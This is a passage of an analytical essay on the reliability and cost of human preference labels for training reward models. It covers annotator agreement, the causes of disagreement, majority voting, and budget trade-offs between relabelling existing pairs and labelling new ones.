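Stiennon and colleagues could separate easy pairs from hard ones because they knew where each summary came from. In the hardest pairs, both summaries came from one model that reinforcement learning had already improved, sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. The easiest pairs compared a human-written summary with a high-temperature summary from an earlier model trained only to imitate people. Two researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. They had written the instructions and cared about the result, so the 15-point difference probably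 comes from the pairs.

If all pairs within each group were alike, 65% agreement would correspond to a 77/23 split and a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1.2. The easy pairs would have an 89/11 split and a gap of 2.1. The closer two answers are, the less two annotators have to differ in taste or attention to choose differently.

The choice of pairs therefore affects the reported agreement rates. The 77% agreement between annotators and researchers comes from pairs in which the same imitation-trained model wrote both summaries, because the researchers had labelled more of those pairs than any other kind. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% agreement across all the reward model's training data. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs to stop the benchmark from becoming too easy. They had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 and kept only pairs whose scores differed by less than 2.5 points.

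Agreement can also fall during a project even if annotators are as careful as before. Developers often collect new comparisons from their latest model, and Ziegler and colleagues point out that pairs of similar outputs from one model play a large part in training. Agreement may fall simply because the model has stopped producing obviously bad answers.

### Unclear prompts and different tastes

*Diverging Preferences* is the most detailed attempt to find out what people disagree about. It examines two datasets. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, who could call a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and its annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between the scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as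 a significant one. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators preferred different answers, but left out pairs on which every annotator had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference.

By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

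MultiPref's 39% isn't directly comparable with the 28% disagreement between two annotators in the summarisation project, because a group of four is more likely to include a dissenter than a group of two. If each of four independent annotators were 83% accurate, at least one would dissent on 1 − 0.83⁴ − 0.17⁴ = 52% of pairs. The 39% therefore doesn't show that MultiPref's annotators disagreed unusually often, though it is also lower because it excludes the mildest disagreements.

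To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten, which they grouped into unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors:

| What the annotators seemed to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
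| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals, in four categories | 4–20% each | 0–4% each |

The columns add up to more than 100% because annotators can disagree about a pair for more than one reason. As an example of an unclear prompt, the researchers describe a user who asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer introduces itself as a server and lists its strengths, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both follow the instruction, so an annotator has to guess which the user meant. In an example of answers that differ in length, a user asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and one model replies in 356 words and the other in 53.

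Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, and that style or unclear prompts play a part in more than 75% of them. Their evidence supports only a weaker conclusion, because they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers without asking the annotators. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so they could nearly always cite length as a cause. They couldn't tell from the text whether an annotator had clicked at random, and their list of causes has no category for carelessness, because "errors" means mistakes in the answers. When three of the researchers assigned causes to 50 more pairs from each dataset, their agreement with each other reached a kappa of only 0.59 and 0.58.

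The analysis shows that most disputed pairs contain something careful people could disagree about. Showing that taste decided the choice would require following individual annotators across many pairs. Someone who likes short answers should keep choosing them, while someone who isn't paying attention should show no such pattern.

The causes also depend on the prompts. Refusals on safety grounds account for 16% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. Questions about harm don't always divide people. The students in Zhou and colleagues' project agreed more often about harmlessness than about helpfulness. Agreement seems to depend on whether one of the answers is actually harmful. GPT-4's choices matched people's on 89% of the harmlessness pairs in RewardBench, which paired refusals with harmful answers. They matched on 78% of those in RMB, a later benchmark where both answers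 could be harmless and annotators had to pick the better one.

Combining the labels hides these differences. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in new pairs. The average gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most called a tie, and 1.22 where they disagreed. The researchers say the model treats disputed pairs much like agreed ones, but 1.22 is about halfway between the other two averages.

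### Agreeing on the facts but not on the weights

Two annotators can notice the same strengths and weaknesses and still choose different answers. Suppose both think that summary A beats summary B by 2 points on coverage and loses by 1 point on accuracy. An annotator who gives coverage a weight of w and accuracy a weight of 1 − w prefers A when

2w > 1 − w, or w > 1/3

The annotator picks A if they give coverage a weight of 0.4, and B if they give it 0.3. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled summaries themselves, they could often tell whether a summary was accurate or grammatical. But most summaries had some fault, so to choose the best one they had to decide which fault mattered least, which they found difficult. Careless annotators were also harder to catch, because an odd choice might only reflect unusual priorities.

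Annotators can also understand the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each annotator would give the same answers if asked again, so retesting would miss the problem. To find it, researchers have to ask annotators how they understood the criterion or look for groups who respond differently to the same kind of item.

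### People who contradict themselves

Annotators also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, where they rated how harmful a request was. Both scales run to 100. The researchers compared the ratings that the same person gave to very similar items and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

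Across all such pairs of items, 20% in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent, while the rates for the median annotator were 56% and 37%. The prevalence in PRISM is uncertain. Its two figures could both be right, because annotators with more repeated items count for more in the rate across all pairs. But the average difference in PRISM was 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 20%. If only 20% of pairs were inconsistent, the other 80% would differ by less than 15 points, and the inconsistent pairs would have to differ by at least 58 points on average. The exact repeats that the researchers examined differed by an average of only 35.

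One person rated the same reply to "Hello", a one-line greeting with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical answers. They classified 57% as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference, and 32% as preferences constructed on the spot from whatever came to mind. The annotator who rated the Kanye West answer, for example, may have seen it first as balanced and later as evasive. The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers defined the two categories. They separated them partly by whether the content offered any basis for a preference, so greetings were bound to count as non-attitudes.

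In PluriHarms, researchers compared 100 annotators' harm ratings for seven pairs of similar requests. Three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, yet an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one request to be more harmful, but annotators rated the milder one more than 15 points higher in 8% of cases.

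That 8% is the most relevant result for preference labels, because they record only an order. A jump from 50 to 100 for the same greeting may reflect a change in how someone uses the scale, and Ziegler and colleagues saw absolute scores drift in this way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their results suggest that contradictions will be most common when annotators have little basis for choosing or several considerations conflict.

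### The form of the question

Developers can ask annotators for a score, a choice between two answers, or a yes/no judgment about each answer. The evidence doesn't show that any one format consistently produces more agreement. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Lian and colleagues cite an earlier video project, VideoScore, in which one trial of multi-level ratings had a kappa below 0.1. But HelpSteer2, which used separate 1–5 scores, had a higher weighted kappa than MultiPref, whose annotators compared answers directly. The prompts and annotators also differed, so the format may not explain these results.

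Lian and colleagues ran a fairer test by giving both formats to the same five people. Annotators agreed 77.3% of the time when they passed or failed a single video and 54.7% when they compared two, which is why the researchers prefer pass/fail. But most of the 23-point difference probably comes from the number of possible answers. For the comparisons, raw agreement of 54.7% and a kappa of 0.35 imply chance agreement of 30%. With three options, chance agreement can't fall below a third, so the annotators must have had at least four, perhaps "A", "B", "both good" and "both bad".

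Passing or failing two videos separately also has four possible outcomes. If annotators match on 77.3% of single videos and their judgments of the two are independent, they will match on both videos 0.773² = 60% of the time. By this estimate, pass/fail questions have an advantage of about 5 points in agreement, and the corresponding kappas are 0.42 and 0.35. Even this difference may be due to chance, because the samples appear to be small. The published alphas are slightly higher than the kappas because alpha corrects for small samples, and the size of the correction suggests about 75 videos and 60 pairs.

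Pass/fail labels also contain less information, since they don't rank two videos that both pass. Lian and colleagues build training pairs by matching any video that passed with any that failed, even when the prompts differ. This works for defects such as extra fingers or objects that fall upwards, but it would be less useful for comparing two competent essays.

Checklists divide the judgment further, into a series of yes/no questions. Lian and colleagues report about 89% agreement for VisionReward, an earlier project that used them. That raw rate may make the method look more reliable than it is. If nine in ten answers to a question are "yes", annotators would agree 82% of the time by chance, and 89% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.39. Someone must also decide how to combine the answers, and a developer who sets the weights is making the decision on which the annotators would have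 differed. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two annotators may name different faults, but each will often accept that the other's is real.

### Carelessness

Some annotators do guess, rush or stop reading. If careful people would always agree and each annotator guessed on a share g of the pairs, two annotators would agree beyond chance only when neither was guessing:

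2a − 1 = (1 − g)²

With 72% agreement, g is 1 − √0.44, or 34%. For guessing to explain all the disagreement in Stiennon and colleagues' project, annotators would have had to guess on a third of the pairs, despite paid training, monitoring and the risk of dismissal. The researchers, whose agreement was 73%, would have had to guess almost as often. Even if annotators guessed on only one pair in ten, eliminating every guess would raise agreement from 72% to 77%.

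The range of individual results also suggests that carelessness had a limited effect there. The least proficient annotators agreed with the researchers on about 65% of the hardest pairs, and the most proficient agreed with them on about 85% of the easiest. But the researchers' agreement with each other rose from 65% on hard pairs to 80% on easy ones, so difficulty alone could account for most of the range.

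Higher agreement between annotators does not necessarily mean better labels. In the InstructGPT study, annotators who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that hadn't taken it agreed 77.3% of the time. With margins of 1.5 and 1.3 points, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The test selected people who could recognise harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. These annotators may have noticed more reasons to hesitate, or the unscreened group may have relied on simpler rules, but neither explanation would make the unscreened labels more accurate.

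The clearest case for poor work comes from Ziegler and colleagues, whose freelancers had to answer quickly. On sentiment, two researchers agreed 62% of the time and two annotators only 38%. The appendix figures make it possible to check whether independent mistakes explain this. With four options, and wrong choices spread evenly among the other three, two people with accuracies p₁ and p₂ match with probability

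a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / 3

Solving this for each group gives an accuracy of about 78% for researchers and 56% for annotators on sentiment. A researcher and an annotator should then match 47% of the time, and the appendix reports 44%, so ordinary carelessness fits the sentiment data well. On summaries, the same calculation gives 77% and 65% and predicts a match on 53% of queries, but the appendix reports only 38%. Chance is a poor explanation for that gap, even with a standard error of 5 points on the 38% and some uncertainty in the prediction. The annotators seem to have agreed with each other for reasons the researchers didn't share, perhaps because they relied on the quick check for copied sentences.

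Carelessness is also hard to distinguish from having no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and did well on unambiguous items, but passing an attention check shows only that someone was reading at that moment. They also report that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation between people, so a developer couldn't use those traits to recruit more consistent annotators.

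### Whether discussion shows that everyone could agree

Stiennon and colleagues agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed comparisons with each other, which seems to contradict this account. If discussion can remove nearly all disagreement, perhaps the original differences were oversights, and annotators could agree perfectly with enough effort.

The paper mentions this figure in part of one sentence, without giving the number of pairs or explaining how the researchers chose which ones to discuss. More importantly, people who have discussed a pair no longer judge it independently, so the formulas that connect agreement with accuracy don't apply.

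Suppose two researchers are each 84% accurate and therefore agree 73% of the time. They then discuss every disagreement until one gives way, which raises their agreement to 100%. If the researcher who is right always persuades the other, they will be wrong only where both were wrong at the start, and their joint accuracy will be 1 − 0.16² = 97%. If the less confident researcher gives way regardless of who is right, their accuracy will stay at 84%.

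A second pair of researchers could distinguish these possibilities by discussing the same comparisons without hearing the first pair's conclusions. The two pairs would agree about 95% of the time if discussion had corrected errors, but 73% of the time, no more often than two individuals do, if it had produced only conformity. Stiennon and colleagues report no such test.

The researchers' other figures suggest that discussing some comparisons did little to improve agreement on others. They had been talking through disagreements since before they wrote the instructions, yet when they judged new pairs alone, they agreed on only 73% of them. Whatever they settled in discussion was either specific to particular pairs or too vague to apply to new ones.

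Discussion can still help. One person may point out that a summary has reversed who broke up with whom, and the other can check the post and confirm it. Even on matters of taste, a team may decide that its chatbot should give short answers, which then gives annotators a right answer for that product. People who can talk to each other can therefore reach 95% agreement, but this takes considerable time, and their agreement isn't evidence that their users would agree.

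### What better instructions can remove

Instructions help most when annotators interpret the task differently. A developer can define "helpful", say when a chatbot should refuse, and tell annotators what to do with an unclear prompt. InstructGPT's annotators could skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. They were also told to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same annotator could correctly prefer one answer under the first rule and the other under the second, so annotators without a shared rule would have disagreed unnecessarily.

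More detailed criteria don't guarantee agreement. For every prompt, Zhou and colleagues gave their students ten features of a good answer, five generated by each of two AI models. The students picked the five they thought most important before comparing the answers, and agreement on helpfulness was still only 70%. The lists may have helped, but the study had no group without them for comparison. Because each student chose which features to count, students could still weigh the features differently. A fixed ranking would probably have produced more agreement.

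A rule about length, format or style can make the labels uniform without changing anyone's taste. Annotators told to prefer the shorter of two complete answers will agree more often. Some annotators and users will still prefer the longer one, but the labels will no longer record that preference. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the developer wants one house style or a record of what people like.

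Clearer instructions can't settle disagreements when two answers are nearly equal, or when annotators have no lasting opinion about what they're comparing, such as a greeting. Letting annotators mark a tie helps with close pairs. Clearer instructions also do little for annotators who aren't reading, so developers need checks and reasonable deadlines to address that problem.

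## What more accurate labels cost and how to spend a fixed budget

If an annotator earns $50 an hour and takes five minutes to judge a pair, each preference label costs $50 × 5/60 = $4.17. A developer who wants more accurate labels can train annotators for longer, hire experts, let annotators discuss the pairs they disagree about, or pay several people to judge each pair. Each of these leaves less money for labeling new pairs, which is often a better use of the budget.

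### The price of one label

Wages and judging times both vary a great deal:

| Illustrative job | Hourly wage | Minutes per pair | Price per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| General annotator, two short answers | $8 | 2 | $0.27 |
| Skilled annotator, two chatbot answers | $50 | 5 | $4.17 |
| Specialist, two long technical answers | $150 | 20 | $50.00 |

These are round numbers, not quoted rates, but specialists do earn much more than general annotators. In this example, the specialist's label costs almost 190 times as much as the cheapest one. The higher wage accounts for a factor of 19 and the longer judging time for a factor of 10.

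Labels cost more than the wage for judging. Stiennon and colleagues paid annotators by the hour regardless of how many comparisons they finished, so every extra step, such as writing down an interpretation of each summary first, cost money. The shared pool of questions for measuring agreement also added to the cost. If 15% of labels go to pairs that someone else has already judged, the price per new pair rises from $4.17 to $4.17 / 0.85 = $4.90. Platform fees and the researchers' time are additional costs.

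Stiennon and colleagues' published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. At $4.17 a label, judging each comparison once would cost about $270,000, and judging each three times would cost about $810,000.

### What a majority vote adds

Under the fixed-answer model, 72% agreement between annotators corresponds to 83% accuracy. Suppose three such annotators judge a pair independently and the developer keeps the answer that most of them chose. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

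q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.57 + 0.35 = 0.92

For any odd number of votes, 2N + 1, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula

q = Σ C(2N+1, i) × p^(2N+1−i) × (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N

where i is the number of wrong votes and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose which votes are wrong.

| Labels per pair | Accuracy of the majority | Price per pair |
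|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | $4.17 |
| 3 | 92% | $12.50 |
| 5 | 96% | $20.83 |
| 7 | 98% | $29.17 |

Each step in the table costs another $8.33. The first step buys 9 points of accuracy, the next 4 and the last 2.

A developer can reach 92% accuracy for less by asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree. The first two agree on 72% of pairs, where a third vote couldn't change the outcome. This method takes an average of 2.28 labels per pair and costs $9.51, and it gives exactly the same results as collecting three votes on every pair.

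Stiennon and colleagues tried majority voting on the pairs that enough annotators had judged. Single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three annotators matched them 77% of the time. (They also report 77% for single annotators, but on a different set of pairs.) If researchers are 83% accurate too, the fixed-answer model predicts

0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78%

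The observed 77% is close to the predicted 78%. The rise from 72% suggests that many of the disagreements were lopsided, with most annotators leaning the same way as the researchers. If 44% of pairs were obvious and the rest were coin flips, individual annotators would also match the researchers 72% of the time, but taking the majority of three wouldn't raise that figure, because three guesses are no better than one. Stiennon and colleagues don't give the number of pairs or a margin of error for this comparison, so the close match may be partly luck. It also doesn't show that voting removed mistakes, because the prediction would still be 78% if annotators and researchers had the same mix of tastes, with 83% preferring the same answer on each pair.

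Voting can't remove mistakes that annotators share. If annotators all judge a quarter of the pairs by the same shortcut, which is right half the time, and are 83% accurate on the rest, a single label is 75% accurate and the majority of three is only 82% accurate. Even unlimited votes wouldn't raise accuracy above 88%, because everyone makes the same choice on the shortcut pairs.

### Training, experts and discussion

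Training is mostly a fixed cost. Ten paid hours at $50 an hour cost $500, which adds $0.25 to each label if the annotator goes on to judge 2,000 pairs and $5 if they leave after 100. This is a good reason to keep trained annotators for a whole project, as Stiennon and colleagues did with the ones who worked well. The effect of training on accuracy is harder to estimate. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators agreed with researchers more than those in the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues, but the hiring, instructions, feedback and pace of work all changed at once, so we can't attribute the improvement to training alone.

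Hiring one very good annotator can be cheaper than combining several ordinary ones. Take three people who are 70%, 80% and 90% accurate. Their majority is right 90.2% of the time, so a developer who pays all three gets almost nothing beyond what the best one would have provided for a third of the price. Sheng and colleagues work this out for accuracies of p − d, p and p + d, where the majority has an accuracy of

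−2p³ + 2pd² + 3p² − d²

With p at 80%, this beats the best annotator only if d is less than about 10 points. To rely on the best annotator instead, the developer must identify that person, which takes questions with known answers or many items labeled by more than one annotator.

Specialists are most worth paying for when general annotators do little better than guessing. If general annotators are 60% accurate on a technical question, a majority vote needs about 40 independent votes to be right 90% of the time, which costs $167 at $4.17 each. One specialist who is 90% accurate costs $50 at the rate in the table above. But if general annotators are 83% accurate, three of them reach 92% for $12.50, and the specialist is poor value. The calculation overstates the majority's accuracy on technical questions, because it assumes independent votes and people without the relevant knowledge tend to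 fall for the same confidently stated mistake.

Discussion takes paid time from both annotators. If two annotators judge each pair separately and talk for five minutes about the 28% of pairs where they differ, the average is 12.8 minutes of paid time, or about $10.70, per pair. Getting a third independent vote on those disagreements instead brings the average to only $9.51. The third voter is right 83% of the time, so discussion produces more accurate labels only if the annotator who is right wins more than 83% of the arguments. That seems plausible when one annotator can point to a sentence in the post, but much less so when they are arguing about style.

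### Pairs on which people are divided

The closer a pair is to an even split, the more votes it takes to find out which answer more people prefer. For the majority of a sample to match the majority of the population with 95% probability, the number of votes must be roughly

n = 1.645² × s(1 − s) / (s − 0.5)²

where s is the vote share. The formula is slightly too low for very small samples, so the first row below uses the exact calculation.

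| Vote share | Votes needed | Price at $4.17 each |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 7 | $29 |
| 70/30 | about 15 | $63 |
| 60/40 | about 65 | $271 |
| 55/45 | about 270 | $1,125 |

The $1,125 buys very little. A 55/45 split corresponds to a score gap of only 0.2 in the Bradley-Terry model, so a reward model that reversed the order with a gap of the same size would be off by 0.4. If the developer wanted to know the vote share itself, 270 votes would still leave a margin of error of 6 points.

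Under the vote-share model, recording only the winner of each vote makes the reward model overstate how strongly people prefer it. If 73% of people prefer summary B of the flea post, a reward model trained on individual labels should learn a reward gap of about 1. But the majority of three people picks B 82% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.5, and the majority of five picks it 87% of the time, for a gap of 1.9. The overstatement grows as a developer combines more votes.

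*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. When a model learns from majority votes, its calibration (how well its predicted probabilities match the real shares) gets worse as the number of labels per item grows. A model trained on all the individual labels should do better if it can represent the uncertainty well enough. So a developer who has paid for three labels should store all three, even if someone later wants the majority vote.

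### More labels or more pairs

To compare a second opinion on an old pair with a first opinion on a new one, a developer needs some measure of what a label is worth. A simple one comes from asking how many labels it takes to learn a weak pattern. Suppose the shorter answer is really better in 55% of pairs. With perfect labels, annotators would choose it 55% of the time. With labels of accuracy p, they choose it

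0.5 + (2p − 1) × 0.05

of the time, which at 83% accuracy is 53.3%. The lean towards short answers looks only 0.66 times as large as it is. The number of labels needed to detect a small lean grows with one over its square, so the developer needs 1 / 0.66² = 2.3 times as many labels. A label of accuracy p is therefore worth about (2p − 1)² perfect labels.

| Labels per pair | Accuracy | Value per pair | Value per label |
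|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 2.28 on average (a third only after a disagreement) | 92% | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.86 | 0.17 |

If new pairs are free, single labelling is much better value. Otherwise, the developer should divide the value by the full cost of the pair and its labels. If a new pair costs c times as much as a label, single labelling gives 0.44 / (c + 1) per unit of money and three labels give 0.72 / (c + 3). The two are equal when c is about 2.1, so three labels are better value only when a new pair costs more than about twice as much as a label, or $8.80 at the price above. Asking for a third vote only when the first two disagree lowers that threshold to about the price of one label.

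The threshold depends heavily on how good the annotators are:

| Accuracy of one label | Cost of a new pair above which three labels pay |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.7 labels |
| 70% | 1.0 label |
| 83% | 2.1 labels |
| 90% | 4.1 labels |

In ordinary chatbot work, a new pair costs little. Users or websites supply the prompts, a model writes both answers, and the price of a label already covers the annotator's reading time. A pair is expensive when a person has to create it. If a cardiologist takes an hour to devise a case and ten minutes to compare two reports on it, a new pair costs six times as much as a label, and collecting three opinions on each pair makes sense. The developer could also generate more reports on the same case and have those compared. These pairs would be almost free to create but would improve the reward model less than pairs from new cases.

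The (2p − 1)² rule is an approximation that assumes annotators err independently and each pair carries only a weak signal about what the model is being trained to learn. It can give the wrong answer when annotators share a bias or when a few examples are enough to learn most of a task.

### What happened when researchers trained models both ways

Sheng and colleagues tested the choice on 12 datasets with yes/no answers, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. They replaced the true answers in the training data with simulated labels that were right with probability p, trained decision trees on those labels, and checked the trees against true answers they had held back. They ran each experiment ten times, dividing the data differently each time.

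When new examples were free, the better choice depended on how accurate the labels were. On the mushroom data, labelling new examples worked better than relabelling a fixed set of 50 when labels were 80% accurate, but relabelling a fixed set of 100 worked better when they were only 60% accurate. The (2p − 1)² rule correctly predicts the 80% result but not the 60% result, because under the rule relabelling is never better when examples are free. The rule probably fails at 60% because the mushroom task is easy. Decision trees trained on clean labels make no mistakes, so after the first hundred examples, label errors limit accuracy more than a shortage of examples does. Decision trees can also fit individual label errors quite closely.

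The result was clearer when a new example cost three times as much as a label. At 60% accuracy, giving every example five labels beat single labelling on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. This fits the rule, by which five labels are worth about 1.7 times as much as one per unit of money. Sheng and colleagues also tried keeping a split vote as weighted copies of the same example instead of replacing it with the majority label. At 60% accuracy this did at least as well as majority voting on every dataset and usually better, but at 80% it made no difference. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) repeated the work with a different measure of performance and reached many of the same conclusions.

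Made-up errors are independent by design, which real ones aren't. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, used labels that people had actually given. With a budget of 12,000 labels, they either labelled 12,000 items once or 4,000 items three times, counting only the labels as a cost. They did this for four language tasks and three models of very different sizes:

| Task | 12,000 items once | 4,000 items three times | 12,000 items with reference labels |
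|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions about news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 30.1 |

The scores are averages across models. Single labelling did better in all 11 combinations of task and model that the researchers ran. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, especially for the news questions, where the standard deviation was about 4.5 points, but the same result in all 11 combinations is unlikely to be due to chance.

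The reference labels in the last column mostly came from combining three or five people's answers, so they would have cost at least three times the budget. They improved the scores by only 0.5 to 1.5 points. Label errors did lower the scores somewhat, but a developer with three times the money might well have gained more by labelling 36,000 items once each, which the researchers didn't test.

None of these experiments trained a reward model on preference labels. Teams that did train reward models also chose, for practical reasons, to label mostly new pairs rather than collect several labels for each pair. Stiennon and colleagues spent most of their money on new pairs, even though their own test had shown that majority voting produced more reliable labels. InstructGPT's developers had one person judge most comparisons, citing cost. They listed this as a limitation, because several labels per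 pair could have shown where annotators disagreed and where no single model would suit everyone.

The best purchase can depend on the size of the budget as well as the prices. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares good labels at $1 each with weak ones at $0.10 across five tasks with two possible answers. The best plan was to buy only weak labels with $64 or less, a mixture with $256 to $1,024, and only good labels above $1,024. Under the (2p − 1)² rule, ten weak labels beat one perfect label at every budget if the weak ones are more than 66% accurate. But while a small project mainly needs more examples, a model with thousands of labels has already learned what it can from weak ones, including any mistakes they consistently contain. A large project may therefore gain more from correcting the labels it has.

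### Choosing which pairs to relabel

Relabelling every pair wastes money on those already labelled correctly. Sheng and colleagues first tried buying more labels for the items whose existing labels were most evenly mixed, but in the long run this did worse than treating all items equally. The method kept buying labels for items with splits such as 600 votes to 400, even though the true answer is hardly in doubt under the fixed-answer model. It never bought more labels for items with three matching but wrong labels, because those labels showed no disagreement.

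They then replaced the mixture with an estimate of how likely the current majority is to be wrong. Before any votes, they treated every value of the underlying vote share as equally likely. The probability that the true share is on the other side of 50% is 31% after 2 votes to 1, 6% after 3 votes to 0, and practically zero after 600 to 400. A 2–1 item therefore gets the next label before a 3–0 item, and a 3–0 item before a 600–400 one.

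The researchers combined this score with a second one that measured how unsure a set of trained models was about the item. Every item began with three labels that were each 60% accurate. Averaged over the 12 datasets and over the course of the labelling, the trained models reached these accuracies:

| How the next item was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All items in turn | 73.7% |
| Uncertainty in the labels | 76.4% |
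| Uncertainty in the models | 78.8% |
| Both combined | 79.5% |

The combined method beat taking items in turn on every dataset. Model uncertainty by itself fell slightly behind on two of them.

Retraining after every few labels is practical for a decision tree but not for a large language model, so Chen and colleagues retrained only once. They labelled 10,000 items, trained a model, picked the 1,000 items whose labels were hardest for the model to fit, and bought two more labels for each, for a total of 12,000 labels. Their best selection method took the items with the largest training loss. Compared with labelling 12,000 items once, it gained 0.1 points on offensive language, 0.4 on the sentence task, 0.7 on sentiment and 0.6 on news questions. These gains are small, but the choice of items mattered. When the researchers relabelled 1,000 items at random, the model they tested did worse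 on all four tasks than it did without any relabelling.

On the sentiment task, 57% of the items with the largest loss had a label that differed from the reference answer. The equivalent for a reward model would be to recheck the pairs where it scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one. Some of those labels will be mistakes. Others will come from annotators with unusual tastes, and two more annotators from the general pool will usually outvote them.

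Developers can also decide when to stop labelling as the labels come in. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes two rules. One is to keep labelling an item until confidence in the combined label passes a threshold, up to a maximum number of labels so that a few difficult items don't use up the budget. This suits a stream of data, or a dataset too large to label in full. The other is to label everything once and then keep adding labels to whichever item is most uncertain until the money runs out. This suits a dataset with fewer items than the number of labels the budget covers.

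In theory, the threshold rule works very well with 83% accurate annotators. Two matching labels give a confidence of 0.83² / (0.83² + 0.17²) = 96%, so with a 95% threshold the developer stops as soon as one answer leads by two votes. This takes 2.8 labels on average and costs $11.61, whereas always collecting five labels would give the same accuracy for $20.83.

When the same rule is applied to a pair on which people are evenly divided, one answer will lead by two by chance after an average of four labels, and the calculated confidence will again be 96%. On a pair that splits people 55/45, the rule picks the more popular answer only 60% of the time. The maximum number of labels limits the cost of such pairs but does not correct the false confidence, which comes from assuming that a right answer exists and that annotators find it 83% of the time.

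### When the labels are for testing a model

A developer who uses labels to compare finished models has a different problem, and studies published since 2024 disagree about how to solve it. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that the best way to find the better of two classifiers with yes/no outputs is to collect one label each for as many items as possible. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend the same for ranking translation systems. They had three professional translators rate every output, then simulated smaller studies with either one rating per item or two ratings for half as many items, to see whether repeating a study would produce the same ranking. They warn that the best balance between items and ratings per item could differ for other tasks.

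A short calculation shows why one label is so often enough. Suppose a system's score is an average over N items with K labels each. Items differ in difficulty, with variance V_item, and labels of the same item differ with variance V_label. The variance of the average is

V_item / N + V_label / (N × K)

With a fixed budget of B = N × K labels, this equals (K × V_item + V_label) / B. Increasing K can only make it larger, because the developer tests fewer items. Label errors also don't change which of two models scores higher, as long as the errors are independent. If labels are 83% accurate, a reward model that is right on 90% of pairs will match 76.4% of them, and one that is right on 85% will match 73.1%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.3.

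In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran simulations based on real ratings of offensive and toxic text. They found that even 5–10 responses per item were often too few to compare models reliably, and that collecting up to 100 per item could be better than spreading the same budget over more items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to five datasets with categorical labels. They also found that more labels per item made comparisons more reliable, and that a total of 1,000 labels or fewer could be enough if each item had more than ten.

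Much of the conflict arises because the studies try to measure different things. Dorner and Hardt ask which classifier is right more often. Homan and colleagues treat the spread of opinion as the truth and ask which model reproduces it better. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives an example of two comments that have the same most common label, although people lean towards "toxic" much more clearly on one of them. A test that keeps only the most common label gives a model no credit for predicting that difference.

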